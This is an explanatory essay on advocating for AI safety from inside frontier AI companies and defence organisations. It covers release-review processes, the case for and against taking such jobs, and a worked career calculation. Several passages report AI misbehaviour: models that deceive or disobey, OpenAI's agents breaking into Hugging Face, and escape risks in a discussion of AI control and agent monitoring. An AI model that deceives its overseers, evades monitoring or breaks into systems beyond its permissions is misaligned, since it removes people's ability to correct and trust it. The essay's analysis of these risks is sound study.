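# Promoting AI safety from inside AI companies and defence organisations

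## What internal advocacy is and who makes the decisions

Internal advocacy means trying to change an organisation's decisions about AI risk while working there. It takes place in defence organisations and at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. "Defence organisations" here covers defence ministries, armed services, military laboratories and weapons-testing offices. The American defence department, the Pentagon, has also been called the Department of War since September 2025.

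Some internal advocates fear loss of control over AI systems, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Others object to harmful military use, such as weapons that choose their targets without a human decision. Some advocates took their jobs to have influence, while others joined for ordinary reasons and came to object later.

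Internal advocates seek influence inside these organisations because many of the decisions are made there. The leading companies write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models reach given levels of capability. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and last updated it in May 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared features include conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and some provision for oversight. California and the European Union now set legal minimums, but company staff still run most of the tests and judge the results. A framework is also only a statement of intent. A gap between an organisation's stated policy and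 its conduct is called decoupling.

### Neighbouring activities

Suppose an engineer tests a model two weeks before its release and finds that it gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, which the planned filters often miss. One of her options is internal advocacy, which here means going to the people who will decide on the release and arguing for a delay.

She could study why the filters fail and build a better one. That is ordinary safety research, which produces knowledge or a tool and can succeed without changing anybody's mind about the release. A real example is work on monitorability, meaning how far humans can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

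She could include the finding in a report that the law requires, which is compliance work. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework largely to meet Californian and European rules, and its staff must assess risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A compliance officer wants to know whether the company has met the rule, while an advocate may think the rule is too weak.

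If she and her colleagues demanded a contractual right to refuse dangerous projects, and were prepared to stop work to get it, they would be organising like a union. If she told a regulator that the company had concealed the test result, she would be a whistleblower, though the law protects only some such reports. If she gave the result to a journalist without permission, she would be leaking it, even if her motive were the same.

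One person can move between these activities in a month, so the labels describe actions better than people. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners who worked on the fairness and accountability of AI products in industry. It describes people with a double role, as agents of change and as workers with careers in organisations that may not reward change. It also uses organisational scholar Debra Meyerson's term "tempered radicals" for employees who push for change in a company through small, persistent steps. The interviews were mostly not about catastrophic risk, so the findings apply to frontier safety teams by analogy, but anyone paid by the organisation they hope to restrain has a similar double role.

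### Voice, exit and counterfactual effect

A dissatisfied member of an organisation can speak up or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. Internal advocacy is voice, a quiet resignation is exit, and a resignation with a public letter combines both.

Judging either response requires estimating its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or the action. For example, an adviser may argue for delaying a release by a month, and the company may then do so. If the security team needed that month anyway, her counterfactual effect on the release date is zero. An adviser who loses every argument may still have an effect if executives, expecting her objections, drop their worst plans before she sees them. These effects are hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened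 otherwise, and the people best placed to guess usually have a stake in the answer.

### The insiders and their powers

Insiders differ greatly in what they can decide. The table lists their usual formal powers. These vary between organisations, and an insider's informal influence can be much greater or much less than their formal power.

| Insider | Can approve or block | Can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
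| Safety researcher | The design of the researcher's own tests | Whether a model is too dangerous to release, and which safeguards it needs |
| Author of company policy | The wording of a draft | Whether the company adopts the policy |
| Ordinary engineer | The engineer's own part in a task, at some risk to the job | Everything else, through a manager or a complaints channel |
| Executive | Release, safeguards, money and staff for safety work | Matters that the board reserves for itself |
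| Board member | With fellow directors, the reversal of an executive's decision | Day-to-day management |
| Military officer | Whether and how to use a system, within orders and the rules of engagement | What the service should buy |
| Civilian official | Funds, contract terms or a formal review, depending on the office | How commanders use the system in an operation |
| Weapons tester | The conduct of a test and the findings in the report | Whether to field the system |

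Researchers and testers know the most about a system's faults, but they produce findings for other people to act on. Rakova and colleagues took their early results to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one of the workshop's recommendations was to create a veto at every level of the organisation. Frontier AI companies have generally not done this, as OpenAI's process for releasing models illustrates.

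### From tests to release at an AI company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area the company defines a "High" level of capability, at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it needs them during development too. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

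Staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They compare the scores with thresholds set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. At this stage, a researcher can object that the tests were too easy to fail, that the team did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or that a system managers consider a minor update should still go through the process.

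The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. Its members may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that they need a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could still occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. This is the most promising stage for someone with a technical objection, because the committee has to weigh written evidence and OpenAI commits to documenting its reasoning.

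But the group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them; OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the executives and can demand reports and, where necessary, reverse a decision. Objectors who fail to persuade the executives can therefore still try to persuade the committee, if they can reach it.

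Employees outside this chain have less influence. Any of them may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the framework. These options are more useful to someone who believes the company is breaking its rules than to someone who thinks the rules themselves are wrong. The Frontier Governance Framework, the document for regulators, names the advisory group, certain senior officers and executive leadership as those who may propose changes to it.

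Another disputed judgement is how far a rival's conduct should affect a company's own safeguards. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval at a higher level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, a decision to go ahead that rests partly on such a comparison needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

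OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026, when a model named Astra was already close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach that level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

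The company has since moved some of the scrutiny to earlier stages of development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. By November it required a safety review before a model could advance from research to use by employees, and from there to outside customers. It had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Objections can now enter the process months before a launch date is set, when a delay is less disruptive. OpenAI says only that its determinations at these earlier stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

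### From requirement to use in a military

A military purchase involves more people. It starts with a requirement, in which a service or command states what it needs a system to do. At this stage, an officer or civilian analyst can object to the purpose itself, for example to letting software pick targets when it could sort images for a human to check. Once the requirement is fixed, most argument is about whether the system meets it.

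The AI company and the defence organisation then negotiate a contract. The company may have red lines, which are uses it says it will refuse under any pressure. The government may ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for any purpose the law allows. If the company agrees to such a clause, the customer's lawyers and commanders will decide most later questions about how the model is used, so the company's employees have their best chance to influence those uses before the contract is signed. Defence officials can also press for limits, or for rights to test the system and inspect its records.

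Lawyers then examine whether the armed forces could use the system legally. According to an essay on the defence site War on the Rocks, this requirement applies to every weapon, autonomous or not, and a weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also requires senior approval for weapons within its scope, before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon can need a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change substantially. An engineer who notices such a change can object on that specific ground and ask for the review, without having to win an argument about autonomous weapons in general.

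DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was setting up a working group to advise on these reviews, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, AI and testing offices, the Joint Staff and the General Counsel. That gives an objector several possible allies, but senior review can still be waived in some cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for continuing to allow this, and judged that the new text did not radically change the 2012 policy. An unnamed official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the update "a clarification, not a major change", intending to reassure. The review is for weapons, so it would ordinarily not cover a language model that a headquarters uses to summarise reports, even if officers later rely on the summaries to choose targets.

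Testers try the system before and sometimes after it reaches the troops. For autonomous weapons, the directive requires adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, so a tester can object that a trial was unrealistic because, for example, the weather was good and no enemy was trying to deceive the sensors. The tester's report can embarrass the people running a programme or delay it, but other officials decide whether to field the system. The commander acts last, and under the same directive must use the weapon with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander can restrict the system or leave it switched off, but by then the money is spent, and the objection covers only one unit or operation.

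### The questions in dispute

People who accept this description still disagree about whether someone worried about AI safety should take such a job. One point of disagreement is whether insiders change decisions at all. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recommends some roles at AI companies, yet in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) it concedes that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations would in many cases probably make no difference, or could backfire. It advises readers not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions, and treats such influence as a possible bonus.

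Insiders may also be unable to speak freely. OpenAI formally has a complaints channel, but an employee with shares, a confidentiality agreement and hopes of promotion may not use it, and a military officer has to consider the chain of command.

Most jobs at a frontier AI company involve or support capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, so an engineer's work may do more harm than her advocacy undoes. 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the standard reply that somebody else would have filled the post, because the company presumably chose the candidate it expected to do the job best, and its high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it is short of talent. On that view, hiring her instead of someone else does advance capabilities, and her advocacy has to outweigh that effect.

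The remaining disagreement is over whether outsiders could do the same job without the entanglement. External evaluators are independent bodies, such as METR, that test a company's models or practices. They aren't on the company's payroll, but they often see less than its staff do. Embedded evaluators, who are external but have continuing, employee-like access inside a company, are an attempt at a middle position. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced such arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat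 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

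## The case for working inside an AI company

People who defend taking a job at a frontier AI company usually make a practical case, and seldom claim that they will win arguments with the chief executive. They argue that staff see a new model's faults before almost anyone else, that only staff can change the model, and that a few of them can get a lot done. They also argue that a frontier company can take useful steps that no one else can, and that if someone who worries about AI turns the job down, someone who worries less will probably accept it. Most people who make this case in public work at such companies, so they are defending a decision they have already made.

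### Seeing the risks first

According to 80,000 Hours, a safety researcher who moves inside an AI company may gain access to stronger models, more computing power, better equipment for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind to work on AI security at Anthropic mainly for the chance to influence the design of frontier models before their release.

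The value of seeing a model early depends on how much models change from one version to the next. Rohin Shah, who heads a safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he thinks a large, unexpected jump in ability between versions is unlikely. If so, outsiders can learn much about the next model from the last one. A model's tendency to misbehave is less predictable, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Finding that kind of fault requires testing the new model itself, and the people who can do that before launch are usually employees.

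Companies also learn how customers use a model after its release. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky gives the example of Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study trends in the use of its models while protecting customers' privacy. Karnofsky advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI, and his marriage to the company's president gives him a large financial stake in it. He says he isn't a neutral party.

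### Getting safeguards into the product

Shah's main argument for company safety teams is that a product such as Gemini, Google's AI model, is hard to change. A single model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, speaking several languages, running quickly and refusing dangerous requests. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage one of the other qualities. His team therefore has more good ideas than it can implement, and over the past year or two it has increasingly needed people who will take an obvious measure and get it working.

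Shah advises people who worry about AI to think of the companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. He thinks the companies do care, but can make only a few safety changes at a time, so someone has to show exactly what to change and why it will do no harm elsewhere. He told Wiblin that safety teams inside the companies probably do more than anyone else to determine which technical safeguards AI systems get. Shah runs one of those teams, which may bias him, but his favourite example of useful outside research fits the claim. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, worked out how to evaluate schemes for monitoring a possibly untrustworthy AI. Shah says this influenced him a good deal, but DeepMind's staff still have to make such a scheme work on Gemini.

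Karnofsky describes similar work at Anthropic, which developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden help. Getting the filters to work took a good amount of effort, and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily took more. An academic group might have invented such a filter but would have struggled to find out what it cost to run on a commercial product.

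### Why a few people might be enough

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and suggested that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She meant this as a criticism, but for someone choosing a career it is also a reason to think that one more person could matter, if so small a group can achieve anything.

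Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, used to assume that if a safety measure made money, somebody would already be doing it, and that if it didn't, the company would probably not allow it. In 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that this was "incredibly wrong". Companies do not usually employ people to look across the whole organisation for missed opportunities, least of all in safety. Their staff are busy, and machine-learning engineers tend to fix the faults they can see today. As a result, many useful measures that nobody would oppose will happen late, or never, unless a safety team takes them up.

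Nanda gives the example of fixing a safety fault by training the model on more examples of good behaviour, which is the standard approach. This often works, but he expects it to fail against a model that deceives people. He wants other methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, to be ready before the company urgently needs them. A team can prepare these methods even if it has no power to block a release.

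### Ten people in an indifferent company

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, applied the small-team argument to a much worse employer. Shlegeris works at Redwood on AI control, meaning techniques that prevent an AI from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. He distinguishes four situations in which people might have to make AI safer:

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants a less than 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that competition will allow companies to be this careful.
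- A "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the risks but is in too much of a hurry to install safeguards carefully.
- A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an "existential war", the developer regards defeat by its enemy as no better than a takeover by AI, and so accepts much greater risks.

His scenario is a version of the rushed unreasonable developer. Ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company sometimes mentions AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. As in many start-ups, people who want to do something can often just do it. But the ten have little political capital, and can carry on only while it is easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

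Their measures must therefore use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team with 3% of the company's computing budget. The measures must also cause colleagues very little trouble, because the company will remove anything that makes other people's work harder. Complicated techniques are acceptable if the team handles the complications itself. The company might keep a program that searches its AI agents' records for suspicious behaviour and alerts only the ten. It probably would not keep a rule that every engineer must get a second signature before starting an agent.

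Shlegeris proposes that the ten do the same three kinds of work that a responsible company would do. They can collect concrete evidence of risk, to make people more willing to act on it. They can install safeguards that make an AI less likely to escape or cause some other disaster. And they can do alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the intended goals, in the hope of producing a model that people could reasonably trust with later decisions.

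The ten's first priority depends on how close the company's rivals are. If several companies are about equally advanced, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own, and leave research for the common good to people elsewhere. If the reckless company is far ahead, more responsible companies should perhaps develop safety techniques that it can adopt. In both cases, most people who worry about AI will be outside the company, and he wants them to produce work that the ten can use.

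Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero." He supports this with a scenario but cites no actual cases. The scenario also supports research on control techniques that are easy to implement, and he says openly that it is part of the reason Redwood does this work.

He thinks the argument applies much less to Anthropic. Many people there would try to install reasonable safeguards anyway, so one more person adds little, although Anthropic may still be a good place to do safety research that others can use. His reasoning therefore favours the companies that engineers worried about AI safety would probably least like to join. Nanda, speaking to Wiblin, was more cautious about sending people to such companies. He wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but expects many people to achieve little where there is less interest in safety. He thinks such a job suits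 someone who can get things done in an organisation, work happily with people they disagree with on important matters, and avoid absorbing the opinions of those around them. He thinks anyone no better than he is at avoiding that influence should probably not take such a job.

### How much the ten could really do

Participants in the discussion under *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much computing power a ten-person safety team would get. The team would make up 1% of a research staff of a thousand, so 1% of the computing budget is a natural first guess. One participant argued for 3%, because the company would like some of the team's projects for other reasons. Shah, whose views on Gemini appear above, suggested 0.3%, arguing that a safety team needs less computing power than a capabilities team and that this company would value its work less. Another critic thought 3% was probably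 more than OpenAI had once promised to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans.

Shah didn't think the difference between 3% and 0.3% mattered much, because a team could do useful work with the smaller amount. His main objection was that almost every useful measure causes colleagues some trouble. Even asking another team for information interrupts somebody. He allowed that the ten might manage to check the company's internal use of AI afterwards, since this would disturb few people.

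Other readers pointed out that the company could keep its teams apart, stop hiring people with such worries, or move its most advanced work to a small trusted group. One defender of the scenario conceded that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Shah's objection deserves weight because he does this job, though one participant replied that Google's production systems are more complicated than most. If Shah is right, ten carefully chosen people might get one or two measures adopted, while ten typical safety researchers might get none.

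### Steps that only a company can take

Karnofsky also argues that a safety-minded company can change the rest of the industry, and he described three ways in his interview with 80,000 Hours. It can make a safety measure cheap and practical, so that rivals have little excuse not to adopt it. It can attract good staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to be responsible too. And it can publish what it learns from its own models, which is useful whatever its rivals do. He thinks a company is much better placed to do all this if its models are among the most powerful or the most popular.

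There is some evidence that practices spread in this way. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced safety frameworks in the year after Anthropic published its own, and thinks that Anthropic's example influenced them. The timing fits that account, but all three companies also faced similar pressure from governments and critics. A second example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave as intended, and it spread across the industry. It also made models more useful to customers, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. Karnofsky acknowledges that people disagree about whether it has made AI safer.

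Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he lists what AI companies are unusually well placed to do: study frontier models and publish the results, demonstrate frightening AI behaviour, support good regulation or a pause, and switch large amounts of AI labour to alignment research when the time comes. However, he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would greatly harm its business. That caution applies most to a pause, which would probably do the most harm.

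Carlsmith had more specific reasons for taking his job at Anthropic, which hired him to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He gave some weight to the objection that such work may matter little because most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, but he still thought the work worth trying. A model might cause a disaster while doing what the document says, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he had asked for. The line between obedience and open defiance is also unclear, and the content of the instructions may affect how reliably a model follows them. The document also bears on other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thought his background suited him unusually well to the work.

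Carlsmith also wanted direct contact with frontier development after years of writing about it. He had been setting out a plan for solving the alignment problem, and hoped to learn what carrying it out would take and what he had missed. That knowledge would be useful to him even if he changed no decision at Anthropic and later left. This is the most secure of his reasons, though it is a better reason to spend a period at the company than to make a career there.

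Carlsmith believes that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He says the job may be the best way for him to help, but that he isn't sure he made the right choice.

### Who would hold the post instead

Karnofsky expects that if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous refused to have anything to do with AI companies, the result would be "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He thinks other companies would take the investment and much of the talent, and would be glad to have fewer rivals. He would like AI progress to be slower, but thinks losing concerned people from the industry would do more harm than the delay would do good. This is his personal judgement, and nobody can test it. It also concerns a mass withdrawal, so it doesn't show how much difference one person makes.

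One person's effect depends on the job. People sometimes defend capabilities work by saying that the next candidate would have done it anyway. 80,000 Hours doubts this, as the previous section explained, and adds that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse the harm of capabilities work must also apply it to the good of safety work. If the next candidate would have done a safety job equally well, the person who takes it adds nothing by doing so.

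Her best answer is that the next candidate would have done the job worse. A 2026 essay, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that companies will pay for some safety work out of commercial interest. It adds that this interest grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But the essay argues that it still matters who does the work. An employee who cares only about visible safety scores might improve them while hiding the underlying problem, and so help to produce a deceptive AI. In that case, hiring the better candidate would have given the company a working safeguard instead of a faulty one.

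### Roles to consider and roles to avoid

80,000 Hours recommends considering technical safety research and engineering, information security, some governance research and advocacy, and work on company policies for releasing models safely. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about its effect on the world. Those other jobs include research on making models more powerful, marketing, communications, fundraising, human resources, most operations work, and sales, which helps to pay for the next model.

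The distinction is how much a job's value depends on the company. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a powerful model from theft is useful no matter how irresponsible its owner is. Communications work mainly helps the company succeed, so it is good only if the company's success is good. The advice draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder.

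The boundary is less clear within technical work, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. Nanda told Wiblin that safety work is probably bad if it doesn't advance capabilities at least a little. He asks whether a project helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. 80,000 Hours accepts that much alignment research speeds up AI somewhat, but guesses that a lot of it still reduces risk overall.

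It also ranks capabilities work by how much it speeds up progress, with training ever larger models at the top and later refinements, such as fine-tuning, lower down. That ranking dates from 2024. Companies have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning after the initial training, so an engineer should not assume that work at that stage is harmless. Applicants should also check which job the company is offering, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety roles to try for other ones.

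### A worked example

One way to combine these considerations is a simple sum:

net value = (change in the probability that a safeguard is adopted × the risk it removes) − harm from faster AI progress − value of the best alternative job

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's safety team offers an engineer a job building a system to monitor the company's own AI agents. If she declines, the company will hire its second choice, and the chance that it adopts a working system will be 40%, compared with 42% if she accepts. A working system would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 chances in a million.

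Her contribution is 2% of 1,000, or 20 in a million. Her work will also make the company's agents more useful and so speed up AI progress, which adds 6 in a million to the risk. Her best alternative is a job with an external evaluator, where she would reduce the risk by 10 in a million. The net value of accepting is 20 − 6 − 10, or 4 in a million, so she should take the job.

The table changes one number at a time. All figures except those in the second column are chances in a million.

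| Case | Change in probability of adoption | Risk removed if adopted | Benefit | Harm from faster progress | Best alternative job | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| The second choice is slightly better than she thought | 1.5 points | 1,000 | 15 | 6 | 10 | −1 |
| The system catches fewer dangerous agents | 2 points | 700 | 14 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
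| Her work helps capabilities more | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| The outside job is more useful | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 15 | −1 |

The first change is the most troubling. The answer reverses if she would raise the probability of adoption by less than 1.6 percentage points. To rely on the calculation, she would have to know whether she would raise it from 40% to 42% or only to 41.5%, and nobody can estimate that so precisely.

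The sum helps show where the disagreements lie. When Shlegeris makes an exception for Anthropic, he is in effect saying that the change in probability is small there, because other employees would install the safeguard anyway. If the change were half a point, the engineer's result would be −11. The change could be much larger at the indifferent company he describes, since perhaps nobody else would try. But Shah's objection implies that it could also be close to zero there, because the engineer's colleagues would have the system removed. Carlsmith says that much of his own uncertainty concerns the last term, the value of what he could do elsewhere.

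When estimates are this rough, Karnofsky advises people to choose by personal fit. Another reason Carlini preferred a company was that he could leave sooner. Founding a security nonprofit or taking a university post would have required a commitment of two or three years to be fair to donors or colleagues. He joined Anthropic for one year, reasoning that if the job went badly, he could leave after two months and harm only himself. The engineer could do the same and replace her guesses with what she learned, provided she decided beforehand what would make her leave.

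## The case against working inside an AI company

The engineer's calculation counts the AI progress that her own work would speed up, but critics of such jobs also object that she would strengthen her employer, lend it her reputation and spend years among colleagues who own its shares. Some critics conclude nobody who worries about AI should work at a frontier company in any role. Others object only to certain jobs, or to so many people choosing the same firm.

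### Strengthening the company

The broadest objection is to the employer itself. It has three premises:

1. A frontier AI company makes a catastrophe more likely, because it speeds up AI development, pushes its rivals to hurry and may build the dangerous system itself.
2. An employee makes the company better at whatever it does.
3. People should not strengthen an organisation that does net harm.

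If all three hold, a worried person should stay away even from the safety team.

The first premise depends on how much harm lost time does. For *Anonymous advice*, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people about jobs that also advance capabilities and published the 11 answers it received, all from 2023 or earlier. One expert imagined an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and 10 years with an AGI to study. If humanity had only five years between the first AGI and the moment somebody destroyed the world with one, studying AGI in that time would solve half the problem. At a steady pace, the other half would take ten years of work before AGI arrived, so a company that brings AGI forward may remove years of work that could not be made up later.

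Another expert answered that one person hardly changes the date. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about a six-thousandth to the total. A third expert disagreed, because a few top researchers produce much of the progress. On that view, a very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. Frontier companies look for exceptional researchers, so counting all authors equally probably understates what their recruits contribute.

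Another reply is that delay can also be dangerous. As 80,000 Hours explains, the supply of computing power might keep growing while AI research slowed. Developers could later use that stockpile to advance very quickly, leaving little time to study models that resemble dangerous ones but are still harmless. This reply is weaker if chipmakers produce so much because of AI companies' own orders.

Carlsmith rejects the first premise as it applies to Anthropic. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, because he thinks the company is unusually likely to do the useful things that only a frontier developer can do. He admits that this comparison may mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company did not exist. He is also less sure than he would like to be, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part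 in it.

However, Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on the answer. An employee normally amplifies everything an organisation does, good and bad, but a particular person's work can do good even if the organisation does net harm. He knows safety researchers at institutions that he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there. He leaves open whether a general moral theory would permit this, and relies on a fairly strong intuition about the people he knows.

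Some critics want governments to halt frontier AI development. They expect the companies to resist, so they would rather people worried about AI campaign from outside. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but says most versions of it provide time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He adds that a company can promote restraint by publishing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. One reader of his essay thought Carlsmith would achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for a treaty, and complained that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

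### A former employee's letter

A year after Carlsmith joined, a former employee challenged the idea that the world is better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had quit about three months earlier, partly because he no longer felt confident of this. He had joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He published the letter on 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

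Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. If a company's staff think they are more likely than their rivals to do good with AI, they have an altruistic reason to stay ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, as desirable. He adds that the company dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions even if its rivals did not.

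He thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and helping China through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also blames its hawkish view of competitors and China for hampering cooperation. He thinks these charges are connected because Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of everyone else. This gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting them, since anyone there who came to think better of OpenAI would also have to think less of their own work.

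He proposes that the companies cooperate on how fast to proceed. He argues that any agreement would need trust, because even external evaluators would leave some matters to judgement. He praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Companies guard such figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs in return. He admits that the measure is only a rough guide to danger, and that OpenAI may prefer it for commercial reasons. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he also argues that Anthropic's good example has little effect on companies that do not trust it. If he is right, Karnofsky's hope that safety practices will spread from one careful company depends partly on how that company treats its rivals.

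Anthropic had already responded publicly to the general charge. *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* recounts that in June 2026 the company wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but warned that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe." Olson, who wrote the article, asks why anyone would be safer if the supposedly responsible company got there first. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described similar reasoning. He said that people at the company "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

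Zarkesh is more convincing about Anthropic's thinking than about its effect on other companies. He watched the strategy change, and the documents for the company's stock market listing fit his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took them to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. But the letter doesn't show how much slower OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Zarkesh also credits the company with some sacrifices of its own, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety.

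His call for trust resembles an answer one expert gave anonymously to 80,000 Hours. The expert thought the main thing people could influence was whether the first few companies to build transformative AI would deal with one another in good faith. In the expert's view, capabilities work at a large company could be worthwhile for someone who, without deception, reduced by 1% the company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small. Nobody can measure such a change, but Zarkesh's former colleagues could do something useful by working towards it without leaving.

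### Safety work that helps the product

A safer model is often also a better product, so a safety team may speed up the development it fears. Good safeguards can also give managers a reason to take more risk. One of the anonymous experts favoured having worried people work across the whole field, but warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of later problems or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

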